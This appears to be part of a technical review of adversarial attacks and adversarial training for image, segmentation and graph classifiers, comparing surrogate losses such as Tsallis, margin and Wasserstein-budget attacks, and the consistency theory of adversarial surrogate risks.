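L_q(p) = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

As q approaches 1 this becomes cross-entropy, and at q = 0 it is 1 − p. For any q below 1 it has an upper limit of 1 / (1 − q). Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^(1−q), so a pixel's pull is roughly proportional to

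p^(1−q) (1 − p)

which is largest at p = (1 − q) / (2 − q). The table gives this quantity for four pixels.

| q | Peak | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cross-entropy) | 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.010 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.0099 |
| −2 | 0.75 | 0.000001 | 0.063 | 0.11 | 0.0097 |

Lowering q reduces the other pixels' contributions to the total gradient without increasing that of the most confident pixel (last column). This is enough to give the most confident pixel more influence over an attack that uses only the signs of the total gradient.

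No single value of q worked best in every setting. On an adversarially trained model for the Pascal VOC image dataset, pixel accuracy at a budget of 12/255 was 52.4% with q = 1 and 31.5% with q = −1. At 4/255, the best value was 0.5, which beat cross-entropy by only 0.2 points. Few pixels are wrong at the smaller budget, so a cross-entropy attack wastes less effort on pixels that are already misclassified. Combining the runs with different values of q lowered accuracy at 12/255 to 27.2%.

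Matyasko and colleagues therefore raise q steadily from −2 to 1 over a single 300-step run. The attack starts by favouring fairly confident pixels and ends by using ordinary cross-entropy. They chose this schedule from six candidates on separate validation images and compared it with five other losses, using Auto-PGD for all. One of these losses, CosPGD, gives more weight to pixels on which the model is confident. The table shows pixel accuracy in per cent for some of the 21 combinations of model and budget. ADE20K contains varied indoor and outdoor scenes, Cityscapes contains street scenes, and DDCAT is an older defence that later attacks broke.

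| Model | ε | Cross-entropy | CosPGD | Jensen–Shannon | Masked | Tsallis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, Pascal VOC | 4/255 | 89.0 | 88.8 | 88.7 | 89.2 | 88.7 |
| Adversarially trained, Pascal VOC | 12/255 | 53.1 | 34.6 | 38.4 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| Adversarially trained, ADE20K | 8/255 | 39.8 | 34.0 | 34.4 | 36.0 | 34.0 |
| DDCAT, Cityscapes | 1/255 | 16.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 4.1 |

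The Tsallis attack was best or tied for best on accuracy in 16 of the 21 settings, and on mIoU in 13. On accuracy, it beat cross-entropy by up to 22.4 points, but the best of the other losses by at most 0.8. Most of the improvement therefore comes from moving weight away from misclassified pixels, which several losses do. The main advantage of the Tsallis schedule is consistency, since masked cross-entropy can do worse when most pixels are still classified correctly.

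### One perturbation for a whole dataset

A universal perturbation is a single δ that the attacker adds to every input. The objective is again a sum of losses that share one δ, but the sum is over images instead of pixels. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) points out that, since cross-entropy (CE) is unbounded, a perturbation that makes the classifier misclassify a single image could in principle push the average loss to infinity. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) calls this a "winner-takes-all tendency". Both papers cap the loss at β by using min(CE, β).

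For K classes, log K would be a natural choice for β, because the attacker would then gain nothing by raising an image's loss beyond the point where an error is certain. With a lower cap, the loss could reach β while the image is still correctly classified, and the attacker would then have no incentive to raise it further.

A universal perturbation also has to work on images the attacker hasn't seen. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports a method that outperformed earlier ones on all five ImageNet models tested with white-box access. The advantage was especially clear when the attacker had few images to learn from.

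### A limited number of changes to a graph

Pixels and images in these attacks share a perturbation, but changing one prediction doesn't necessarily leave less of the budget for changing another, as it often does in a graph. For example, a graph neural network might classify scientific papers using the citations between them, and an attacker might be able to add or remove a fixed number of these links across the whole graph.

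In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) often saw cross-entropy rise on large graphs while accuracy stayed the same. On PubMed, a graph of 19,717 papers, an attacker who could change 1% of the links spent much of the budget on papers the model already misclassified. A margin loss capped at zero avoids this, but it gives every correct prediction the same weight, however confident. In the worst case, the attacker spends the whole budget on confident predictions without changing any of them.

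A recommended loss for these attacks is tanh(M), where M is the margin loss. Its slope is steepest at the decision boundary and flattens on both sides, so the attacker concentrates on predictions that take little of the budget to change. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) uses the same loss to attack graph transformers, a newer type of network.

Masked cross-entropy made a greedy attack far stronger but hardly improved PGD. Geisler and colleagues think PGD gains little because a prediction drops out of the gradient once it becomes wrong. When PGD then scales back the changes to fit the total budget, it weakens the ones that caused the error, and the prediction can become correct again. The ℓ∞ projection in segmentation limits each colour value separately, so changing one pixel doesn't reduce the budget for another. This may be why masking works better there.

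### A budget on the average distance

An attacker can also have a budget for the average distance that inputs move across a dataset. Researchers express this with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move one distribution to turn it into another. If the labels stay fixed and input i moves a distance s_i, the constraint of order p is

average of s_i^p ≤ ε^p

With p = 1 the limit applies to the average distance, and with p = 2 to the average squared distance. As p goes to infinity, it becomes the usual separate limit of ε for each input. (The title of *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) refers to something else, a limit on perturbations within a single image.)

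Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, show that finding the highest error rate for p = 1 is a fractional knapsack problem. Every error counts equally and uses budget equal to the distance from the input to the nearest misclassified point. The attacker therefore starts with the errors that use the least budget and stops when the budget runs out. For p = 2, each error uses the squared distance.

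In this example, four equally weighted points are at distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 from an error, and ε = 1. The table shows how much of each point the attacker moves.

| Distance to an error | Separate budgets | Average squared distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | all | all | all |
| 1 | all | all | all |
| 2 | none | 69% | all |
| 3 | none | none | 17% |
| Error rate | 50% | 67% | 79% |

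Each point has a weight of a quarter, so with a budget on the average distance, moving the first three points uses 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. That leaves 0.125, enough to move a sixth of the last point. With squared distances, moving the first two uses 0.0625 and 0.25, which leaves 0.6875, less than the 1 needed to move the third. Moving part of a point makes sense if the point represents many similar inputs, or if the attacker moves it with a certain probability.

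Sharing the budget helps the attacker because the nearest point needs only half of its separate allowance, and the attacker can use the rest on other points. An average budget also causes errors however small it is. At ε = 0.1, separate budgets produce no errors in this example, but a budget on the average distance lets the attacker move 80% of the probability mass at the nearest point, for an error rate of 20%.

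### How a cross-entropy attacker would spend it

Suppose a two-class linear classifier is applied to the four points, and each point's margin m equals its distance to the boundary. The loss is then log(1 + exp(−m)), and moving a point by s lowers its margin by s. The table compares three ways to divide the same average-distance budget among the points.

| Attack | Rise in average cross-entropy | Error rate |
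|---|---|---|
| Buy the nearest errors first | 0.32 | 79% |
| Move the nearest point by 4 | 0.76 | 25% |
| Move 4% of the nearest point by 100 | 0.99 | 1% |

The logistic loss gets steeper as the margin falls, so moving a point a given distance raises the loss more if the point is already misclassified. The attacker can therefore always raise the average loss more by moving a smaller share of the data farther. As that share shrinks, the increase in average loss approaches 1 and the error rate approaches zero.

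Squared distances discourage such long moves. With p = 2, the cross-entropy maximiser moves the four points by about 1.60, 1.14, 0.34 and 0.11. The error rate is 50%, compared with the 67% achievable with the same budget. The nearest point moves more than three times as far as necessary to change its prediction, and moving the two furthest points changes neither of theirs.

Pixel values have a limited range, so an attack can't move an image arbitrarily far. But that range is about 32 times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which still leaves plenty of room for this kind of waste.

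Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, adapted PGD to average budgets. For p = 2, each image's step is proportional to the dual norm of its gradient, and the first-order estimate of the rise in average loss is

ε × √(average of ‖g‖*²)

Suppose two images have loss gradients with norms 1 and 7. If each image can move by at most ε, the estimated rise in average loss is 4ε. If only the average squared distance is limited, to ε², the attack can move the first image by 0.2ε and the second by 1.4ε, for an estimated rise of 5ε. The larger rise in loss may not mean more errors, though, because the classifier may already misclassify the image with the larger gradient.

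They therefore also tried a rectified DLR loss, which equals DLR while the prediction is correct and zero once it is wrong. The table shows the average percentage accuracy of leading RobustBench models. AutoAttack used separate budgets, and the other attacks used a p = 2 budget with the same ε.

| Norm and ε | AutoAttack | Cross-entropy | DLR | Rectified DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.66 | 61.32 | 79.00 | 45.46 |
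| ℓ2, 0.5 | 75.78 | 74.62 | 78.69 | 61.69 |

Any perturbation allowed under separate budgets is also allowed under a p = 2 budget, so the true accuracy under the p = 2 budget can't be higher than AutoAttack's figure. Cross-entropy under ℓ∞ and plain DLR under both norms therefore missed errors that AutoAttack had already found. Rectifying DLR lowered its ℓ∞ result by more than 33 points, a far larger effect than the choice of loss usually has on these models.

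### Searching first, allocating afterwards

In their Wasserstein distributional attack, Le and colleagues use gradients only to find errors. They then choose which of these errors to spend the budget on by counting errors rather than by using a surrogate loss.

The first stage searches for a nearby error for each correctly classified image:

1. Pick the rival classes with the highest logits, three of them on CIFAR-10.
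2. For each rival, take up to 16 steps of size ε/4 that raise its logit relative to the true class's.
3. At the first error, repeatedly halve the interval between the last correct point and the wrong one, to get close to the boundary.
4. Keep the nearest error found for any of the rivals.

The search can extend up to 4ε from the image, since a distant error may still fit within an average budget. Other attacks can also provide candidates.

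The second stage divides each image's weight between the original and its candidates to maximise the total weight on errors, subject to the limit on the average p-th power of the distances. This is a linear program, so a computer can solve it exactly for a given list of candidates. For p = 1 or 2, some optimal solution splits the weight of at most one image. If each image has its own budget ε, this stage only checks whether each image has a candidate error within ε.

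The solution is exact only for the candidates the search finds, so the measured accuracy is still too high if the search misses an error or finds one that is not the closest.

On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, a small residual network with a clean accuracy of 84.59%, the lowest accuracies at ε = 8/255 were:

- 55.54% with separate budgets, using candidates from AutoAttack;
- 25.19% with a budget on the average squared distance, using the new search;
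- 12.89% with a budget on the average distance, also using the new search.

AutoAttack's candidates gave 34.96% and 18.93% under the two average budgets, although AutoAttack took 104 minutes and the new search took four minutes. With separate budgets, the new search did worse than AutoAttack, at 58.54%. An attack with separate budgets only needs to find an error somewhere within ε, while under an average budget it helps to find the nearest error.

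For p = 2, the attack by Bai and colleagues gave 46.71% on its own and 31.42% when Le and colleagues used it to supply candidates. Not all of this improvement comes from reallocating the budget, because Le and colleagues also ran the attack at 4ε and moved the errors it found closer to the boundary.

The wider comparison covers ten CIFAR-10 models, four CIFAR-100 models and four ImageNet models, with ε halved for ImageNet. The table shows mean accuracy in per cent after the second stage, for candidates from four sources. The minimum-margin attack is by Gao, Wang and colleagues.

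| Dataset | p | New search | Minimum-margin | Bai and colleagues | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 29.52 | 36.91 | 33.63 | 40.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 17.97 | 22.43 | 21.67 | 25.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 9.08 | 13.53 | 14.21 | 20.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 2.80 | 2.43 | 3.87 | 6.16 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 17.71 | 24.49 | 25.06 | 28.26 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 8.84 | 11.42 | 13.53 | 13.47 |

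With p = 2, the new search was the best source, or tied for best, on all 18 models. The most accurate CIFAR-10 model under separate budgets fell from 73.82% to 42.57% with p = 2 and 28.53% with p = 1. These drops don't mean that AutoAttack had overestimated the model's robustness by 30 or 45 points. The attacker is allowed to do more, including changing some images by up to 32/255. (Le and colleagues also prove that cross-entropy can rank models differently from their error rates under such budgets.)

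### Who could have such a budget

A shared perturbation is realistic when the attacker acts before the model makes its separate predictions. For example, altering a street scene affects every pixel prediction at once, and putting a transparent sticker on a camera lens affects every picture the camera takes. A universal perturbation also saves the attacker from computing a new one for each input.

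A total budget makes sense when changes take money or effort. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) studies attacks that change the structure of a graph to mislead a detector. Its attack lowers the average of σ(z) over labels that apply and σ(−z) over labels that don't, where z is the label's logit and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). As with tanh(M), the gradient is largest near the decision boundary. A criminal who pays for every extra transaction could well face a limit on the total. But they would want particular accounts to escape detection, and an error on any account lowers the average accuracy by the same amount.

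An average-distance budget is harder to find in practice. It would suit an attacker who alters a stream of inputs and has to keep the average change below a monitor's alarm threshold. To cause the most errors, the attacker would change every input that can be misclassified with a change smaller than some cut-off. They could estimate the cut-off from a sample of earlier inputs, so they wouldn't need to see the whole stream first. If people inspect the inputs one by one, though, a few large changes could reveal the attack, so each input would also need its own limit. An attacker with a single malware file to hide gains nothing from an average budget, because there are no other files to average over.

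Wasserstein budgets can also describe uncertainty about the data, even when there is no attacker. Bai and colleagues use them to bound accuracy on new data, since a training sample differs from the distribution it came from. They rely in part on a result that bounds the expected Wasserstein distance between the sample and the distribution by a constant times N^(−1/n), for N data points with n coordinates. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and 3,072 coordinates, N^(−1/n) is 0.996, so the bound is barely smaller than for a single image.

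## Training on and ranking models by the worst-case loss

In adversarial training, the defender looks for the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk, which is the maximum loss an attacker can cause on each example, averaged over the data. In practice, each training step runs an attack such as PGD on a batch of images, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The defender wants a low adversarial error, which is the adversarial risk under the zero-one loss, but trains on a surrogate such as cross-entropy.

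Dividing the adversarial cross-entropy risk by log 2 gives an upper bound on the adversarial error, but the bound is useless when the risk is above log 2 (about 0.69), because it then exceeds 1. When classes overlap, even the best classifier may have a risk that high. The defender then needs to know whether bringing this surrogate risk close to its minimum also brings the adversarial error close to its minimum.

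### Consistency and calibration

A loss is adversarially consistent for a data distribution if, whenever the adversarial surrogate risk of a sequence of classifiers approaches its minimum, their adversarial error does too. If this holds for every distribution, the loss is simply called adversarially consistent. Both minima are taken over all possible classifiers, including ones no network could represent. Most of the theory covers two classes, with a score f(x) whose sign gives the prediction and a loss h(m) that depends on the margin m = y f(x).

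Calibration is the same requirement applied to one input at a time. Suppose the label of an input x is +1 with probability η. The surrogate loss is calibrated if any classifier that nearly minimises its expected value at x also nearly minimises the expected error there.

Without an attacker, calibration and consistency coincide for continuous losses of this kind, because a classifier can choose its score at each input separately. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that a convex loss has both properties exactly when its derivative at zero exists and is negative. The logistic and hinge losses meet this condition. With an attacker, the score at one point affects the worst-case loss of every input within ε of it, so the classifier can no longer choose each score separately. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that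 calibration is still necessary for consistency but may no longer be sufficient.

### Two classes in one small ball

*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) adapts an example from Meunier and colleagues in which every convex loss fails. Both classes are equally common and uniformly distributed over the same ball of radius R. The attacker's budget is 2R, which is enough to move any input to any other point in the ball.

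The inputs carry no information about the labels, so no classifier can have an error below 50%. A classifier that always predicts the same label has an error of exactly 50%, with or without an attacker. For a convex loss, the average of h(m) and h(−m) is never below h(0), so the lowest possible surrogate risk is h(0). A classifier that gives every input a score of zero achieves this risk. If zero counts as a prediction of −1, this classifier always predicts −1, so it also has the lowest possible error.

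Suppose the score is a tiny positive number at the centre of the ball and the negative of that number everywhere else. The attacker can move any class +1 input away from the centre and any class −1 input onto it, so every input is misclassified. The table gives the results for the logistic loss.

| Score at the centre | Score elsewhere | Adversarial logistic risk | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
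| 0 | 0 | 0.6931 | 50% |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7444 | 100% |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.6982 | 100% |
| 0.001 | −0.001 | 0.6936 | 100% |

The risk approaches its minimum while the error stays at 100%. Without an attacker, all four classifiers would have an error of 50%, because the sign of the score makes no difference where both labels are equally likely. Under attack, the classifier has to predict the same label throughout the ball to keep the error at 50%, but a convex loss hardly penalises mixed signs if the scores are small enough.

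### Losses that avoid the failure

The first results concerned linear classifiers, for which Bao, Scott and Sugiyama proved in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) that no convex loss is calibrated under attack. Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani explain in *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (2024) that when η is close to 1/2, a convex loss puts the best score close to zero. If the weights have length 1, an ℓ2 attacker can change the score by up to ε, so it can make a score within ε of zero wrong for either label. Bao and colleagues recommended certain non-convex losses instead, such as a horizontally shifted ramp loss (a hinge loss with a ceiling).

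Awasthi, Frank and colleagues extended the analysis to non-linear classifiers in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021). According to Zhong's *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), they also showed that a calibrated loss can fail to be consistent under attack, and found extra conditions that prevent this.

Meunier and colleagues then removed the restriction to particular kinds of classifier and proved that no convex loss is calibrated or consistent. They showed that a calibrated loss must not have its lowest average of h(m) and h(−m) at m = 0. They also noticed that earlier papers had counted a score of zero as an error for both labels, which they consider unsuitable for studying consistency. As candidates for consistent losses they proposed "shifted odd" losses, such as the shifted sigmoid

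h(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(m − τ)), with τ > 0

Frank and Niles-Weed confirmed that these work and found the exact condition. A continuous loss that never increases with the margin and falls to zero for large margins is adversarially consistent if and only if

lowest value over m of ½h(m) + ½h(−m) < h(0)

With τ = 1, the shifted sigmoid has h(0) = 0.73, while the average falls towards 0.5 as m grows. In the ball example, tiny scores of mixed sign therefore have a risk of about 0.73, while the risk of a large constant score approaches 0.5. The ordinary sigmoid, with τ = 0, fails the test because the average is exactly 0.5 at every m, so being non-convex isn't enough. The shift gives a score of zero a high loss, which pushes scores away from zero even where both labels are equally likely.

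Consistent losses have a practical drawback. The shifted sigmoid is nearly flat for badly misclassified inputs, so its gradient does little to correct these errors during training.

### When the data make a convex loss consistent

Two identical classes in a ball are an unusual dataset. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, studies which other distributions make the common convex losses adversarially inconsistent. If the inputs have a probability density, such a loss is adversarially consistent for a distribution exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier, the one with the lowest adversarial error, is unique up to degeneracy.

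Two optimal classifiers are equivalent "up to degeneracy" if every way of labelling the points on which they disagree gives another optimal classifier. In the ball, always answering +1 and always answering −1 are both optimal, and they disagree everywhere. Mixing their answers can raise the error from 50% to 100%, so the two classifiers aren't equivalent, and convex losses fail.

The same thing can happen with normal distributions. Suppose two equally common classes have a standard deviation of 1 and centres at −1 and 1. At ε = 0.5, the best boundary is halfway between the centres, with an adversarial error of 31%. At ε = 1.5, that boundary has an error of 69%, so it is better to assign every input to the same class, which gives an error of 50%. Either class gives this error, so the optimum is no longer unique. Frank shows that the optimum for such a pair is unique only while ε is below half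 the distance between the centres.

Beyond that point, the attacker can shift both classes onto the same distribution, and the argument from the ball applies again. If a classifier gives tiny scores whose sign alternates in stripes narrower than ε, the attacker can always reach the wrong sign, so the error is 100% even though the surrogate risk can be arbitrarily close to its minimum.

If the two bell curves instead share a centre and have different spreads, uniqueness holds at every budget. An earlier paper by Frank, *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), describes a distribution for which uniqueness fails at every positive budget, even though the best classifier without an attacker is unique. A defender therefore can't use the clean problem alone to determine whether a convex loss is safe. General conditions for uniqueness are still unknown, especially with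 more than one input coordinate.

The table shows which combinations of data and loss are consistent.

| Data and budget | Logistic or hinge | Shifted sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Classes more than 2ε apart | yes | yes |
| Equal bell curves, ε below half the distance between centres | yes | yes |
| Equal bell curves, larger ε | no | yes |
| Bell curves with one centre and different spreads | yes | yes |
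| Identical classes in a ball, ε = 2R | no | yes |

Frank (2025) states in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* that the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when some optimal attack leaves no share of the data at points where both classes are equally likely. These are the points where a convex loss favours a score of zero.

The first row of the table probably applies to the CIFAR-10 training images at 8/255, since the lowest possible adversarial error on them is at or near zero. In that case, the worst-case cross-entropy can also be brought arbitrarily close to zero, and the log 2 limit then implies that the error reaches zero, for any number of classes. Inconsistency in this sense is therefore unlikely to explain why the adversarial error of trained networks is so far above the lowest possible value.

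Real networks may still be unable to reach that minimum. Zhong's dissertation proves that, for most of the restricted sets of classifiers that people use, worst-case convex losses have no useful error bound that holds for every distribution. The dissertation also derives smooth adversarial versions of cross-entropy and related losses. In its experiments, training on these losses gave higher clean and robust accuracy than TRADES in every setting.

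### How fast the error falls

Consistency describes only the limit, so it doesn't bound the excess error when training stops slightly short of the lowest risk. Without an attacker, that bound depends strongly on the loss. If a classifier's hinge risk is 0.005 above its minimum, its error is at most 0.5 percentage points above the lowest possible error. With the logistic loss, the same excess risk allows up to 10 points, because the bound grows roughly as the square root of twice the excess risk.

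Frank proves the first bounds of this kind for the risks that adversarial training normally uses:

- If the loss is adversarially consistent, the excess error is at most a constant times the excess risk.
- Other losses, including convex ones, have a bound of the same form under mild conditions if, after the optimal attack, the probability of each label stays at least a fixed distance from 1/2.
- If a loss is consistent only for certain distributions, it has a bound for each of them, but the bound depends on the distribution.

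No single bound can cover every distribution for a convex loss, because the error in the ball example stays 50 points too high no matter how small the excess risk becomes. It is not known whether the new bounds are the best possible.

### Training on a different attack loss

All of these results assume the attacker and the defender use the same loss, but Robey and colleagues give each a different loss. Their training method runs BETA, the attack that maximises the margin loss for each incorrect class in turn, and then lowers the cross-entropy on the perturbed image that BETA returns.

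The highest cross-entropy within the budget, divided by log 2, is a valid upper limit on the number of errors, because it is at least as high as the loss at any error, and that loss is at least log 2. "Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game" therefore overstates the problem when it argues that ordinary adversarial training gives no guarantee of robustness because the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy may not cause an error. BETA's perturbation does give a tighter limit. In the earlier ten-class example, output A was correct with a loss of 2.12 and output B was wrong with a loss of 0.80. Ordinary adversarial training would pick A, which gives a limit of 3.06 errors, and BETA would pick B, which gives 1.15. The true number is 1. Either limit can fail if the attack doesn't find the maximum of its objective.

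For two-class problems, Mianjy and Arora's *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* also gives the attacker a different loss, the reflected loss −h(−m) instead of h(m). For the logistic loss this is −log(1 + exp(m)). It still rises as the margin m falls, so the exact maximiser on a single input is unchanged, and any improvement in the attack must come from the search for it. The reflected loss is steepest on confident correct predictions and almost flat on badly wrong ones, the reverse of the ordinary logistic loss. Robey and colleagues report that this approach improved robustness and comes with a guarantee that training converges.

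### Robust overfitting

During adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks soon after the first learning-rate cut and then declines. This decline is called robust overfitting. Robey and colleagues claim that the mismatched attack loss causes it and that BETA training eliminates it.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several methods, using a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table shows accuracy (%) at the best checkpoint, chosen on separate validation images, and at the last checkpoint.

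| Training method | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | BETA attack | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 → 83.21 | 46.74 → 39.90 | 43.64 → 40.21 | 44.36 → 42.62 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64 → 81.42 | 47.85 → 42.31 | 44.31 → 40.97 | 43.34 → 41.33 |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02 → 86.67 | 44.02 → 43.22 | 42.62 → 42.61 | 41.44 → 41.02 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37 → 85.30 | 45.67 → 45.39 | 44.54 → 44.36 | 44.32 → 44.12 |
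| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 → 81.72 | 49.96 → 48.67 | 46.91 → 45.90 | 45.27 → 45.25 |

Under ten steps of PGD, the robust accuracy of the network trained with ordinary PGD fell by 6.84 points between the two checkpoints, while that of the network trained with ten steps of BETA fell by 0.28. Under Auto-PGD, the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell by only 1.74 points, but this run probably missed errors that ten-step PGD found. Auto-PGD is usually the stronger attack, yet the network's last checkpoint had a higher robust accuracy under it (42.62%) than under ten steps of PGD (39.90%).

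The lowest accuracy under any attack is the best available estimate of robust accuracy. By this measure, which includes a 40-step PGD attack missing from the table, robust accuracy fell from 43.64% at the best checkpoint to 39.45% with ordinary training, and from 44.32% to 44.12% with ten-step BETA training. Ordinary training therefore did overfit more in this experiment. But the best checkpoints are only 0.68 points apart, so a defender who stops training early gains little robustness from BETA.

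It is much less clear whether the attack loss causes the improvement. With ten steps per rival class, BETA training also uses nine times as many attack steps as ordinary training, so the extra computation or the greater variety of perturbations could explain the improvement. Training with nine ten-step PGD runs on cross-entropy, and separately with a single ten-step run on the margin loss, would help distinguish these causes.

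The timing also fits poorly with the claim. The attack uses the same loss throughout training, but robust accuracy starts to fall only after the learning rate drops at epoch 100. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* proposes that the network then starts to memorise hard training images, which fits the timing better. Too small a training set could also contribute to the fall.

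These explanations do not rule out a contribution from the attack loss. For example, perturbations from several rival classes may be harder to memorise than those from a single PGD run. BETA would then reduce overfitting, but other ways of varying the perturbations might work equally well.

### Ranking models by worst-case loss

Consistency concerns only classifiers whose risk is close to the minimum. Two trained models may both be far from it, so consistency alone doesn't show whether we can choose between them by comparing their worst-case losses.

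Le and colleagues prove that this is safe in general only for losses that amount to the zero-one loss. Suppose that the worst-case loss has to put any two classifiers in the same order as their worst-case error, on every finite dataset and at every budget. This holds if and only if

L = b_y + a × (zero-one loss)

where a is a positive constant and b_y depends only on the label. The theorem covers separate budgets for each input as well as limits on the average distance.

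The condition requires every correct output for a given label to have the same loss, and cross-entropy violates it. In the paper's simplest example, a classifier gives the first of two classes a score of t and the second a score of 0, whatever the input. On data from the first class, it is always right for any positive t, and no attack can change its output. Yet its cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(−t)), which is 0.64 at t = 0.1 and 0.05 at t = 3, so the loss ranks the classifier with t = 3 far above the one with t = 0.1, even though they are equally accurate.

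Multiplying a model's logits by a positive constant also generally changes its worst-case cross-entropy but not its robust accuracy, so ranking by worst-case cross-entropy can place one model above another that makes the same prediction on every input.

Their second theorem shows that ranking by worst-case loss can be almost completely wrong. For cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR and many other losses, there are datasets on which a classifier with nearly 100% adversarial error has a lower worst-case loss than one with no errors. The table gives a two-class example with cross-entropy. The outputs are constant around each input, so the attacker can't change them.

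| Classifier | True class's lead over the other class | Average cross-entropy | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.001 on 99% of inputs, 3 on the rest | 0.687 | 99% |
| Second | 0.001 on all inputs | 0.693 | 0% |

In the proof for separate budgets, the bad classifier gets every unchanged input right. The attacker can move nearly all inputs to a single point that the bad classifier misclassifies, where the loss is only slightly higher than the good classifier's loss.

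With two classes, cross-entropy and the margin loss have the same best perturbation for each input, but either can still rank models wrongly, even with a perfect attack, because the losses are averaged. An adversarially consistent loss can also do this. The shifted sigmoid, for example, meets the conditions of the second theorem because it falls smoothly as the margin grows, and so depends on confidence as well as correctness.

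### What the theorems require

The first theorem's requirement is very strict because it must hold for every dataset and any two classifiers. A dataset can be a single point, and a classifier can be any function that assigns scores to inputs, however artificial. A loss is disqualified if even one pair of classifiers violates the requirement on one dataset. Le and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when inputs are limited to a bounded range, as pixel values are.

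The theorems therefore don't show how often the ranking is wrong among networks that people train in practice. Networks with similar architectures and training may have similar confidence, and their worst-case losses might then follow their errors closely. A wrong ranking is more likely when one method produces much larger logits than another, or trains on smoothed labels, which discourage high confidence.

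Le and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 with eight other trained models on CIFAR-10, looking for cases where accuracy under attack and cross-entropy rank the models differently. On the full test set, one of the eight had higher accuracy under attack than the ResNet-18 but also higher cross-entropy, under every type of budget they show. They took the worst case of both measures over the same candidate images, which came from their search for nearby errors. That search stops close to the decision boundary, so a search for the highest cross-entropy could find much larger values and might reverse which of the two models has the higher loss.

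They also selected individual test images to illustrate the second theorem. For each pair of models, they found an image that one model misclassified even without an attack and the other classified correctly at every candidate point, yet the model that was wrong had the lower cross-entropy. On a dataset consisting of that one image, the worst-case loss therefore ranks a model with 100% error above one with no measured errors. With ten classes, such images need not be unusual, because the losses of correct and incorrect predictions overlap over a wide range. Because the researchers picked the images for this purpose, the examples show that this can happen with trained networks, but not how often it does.
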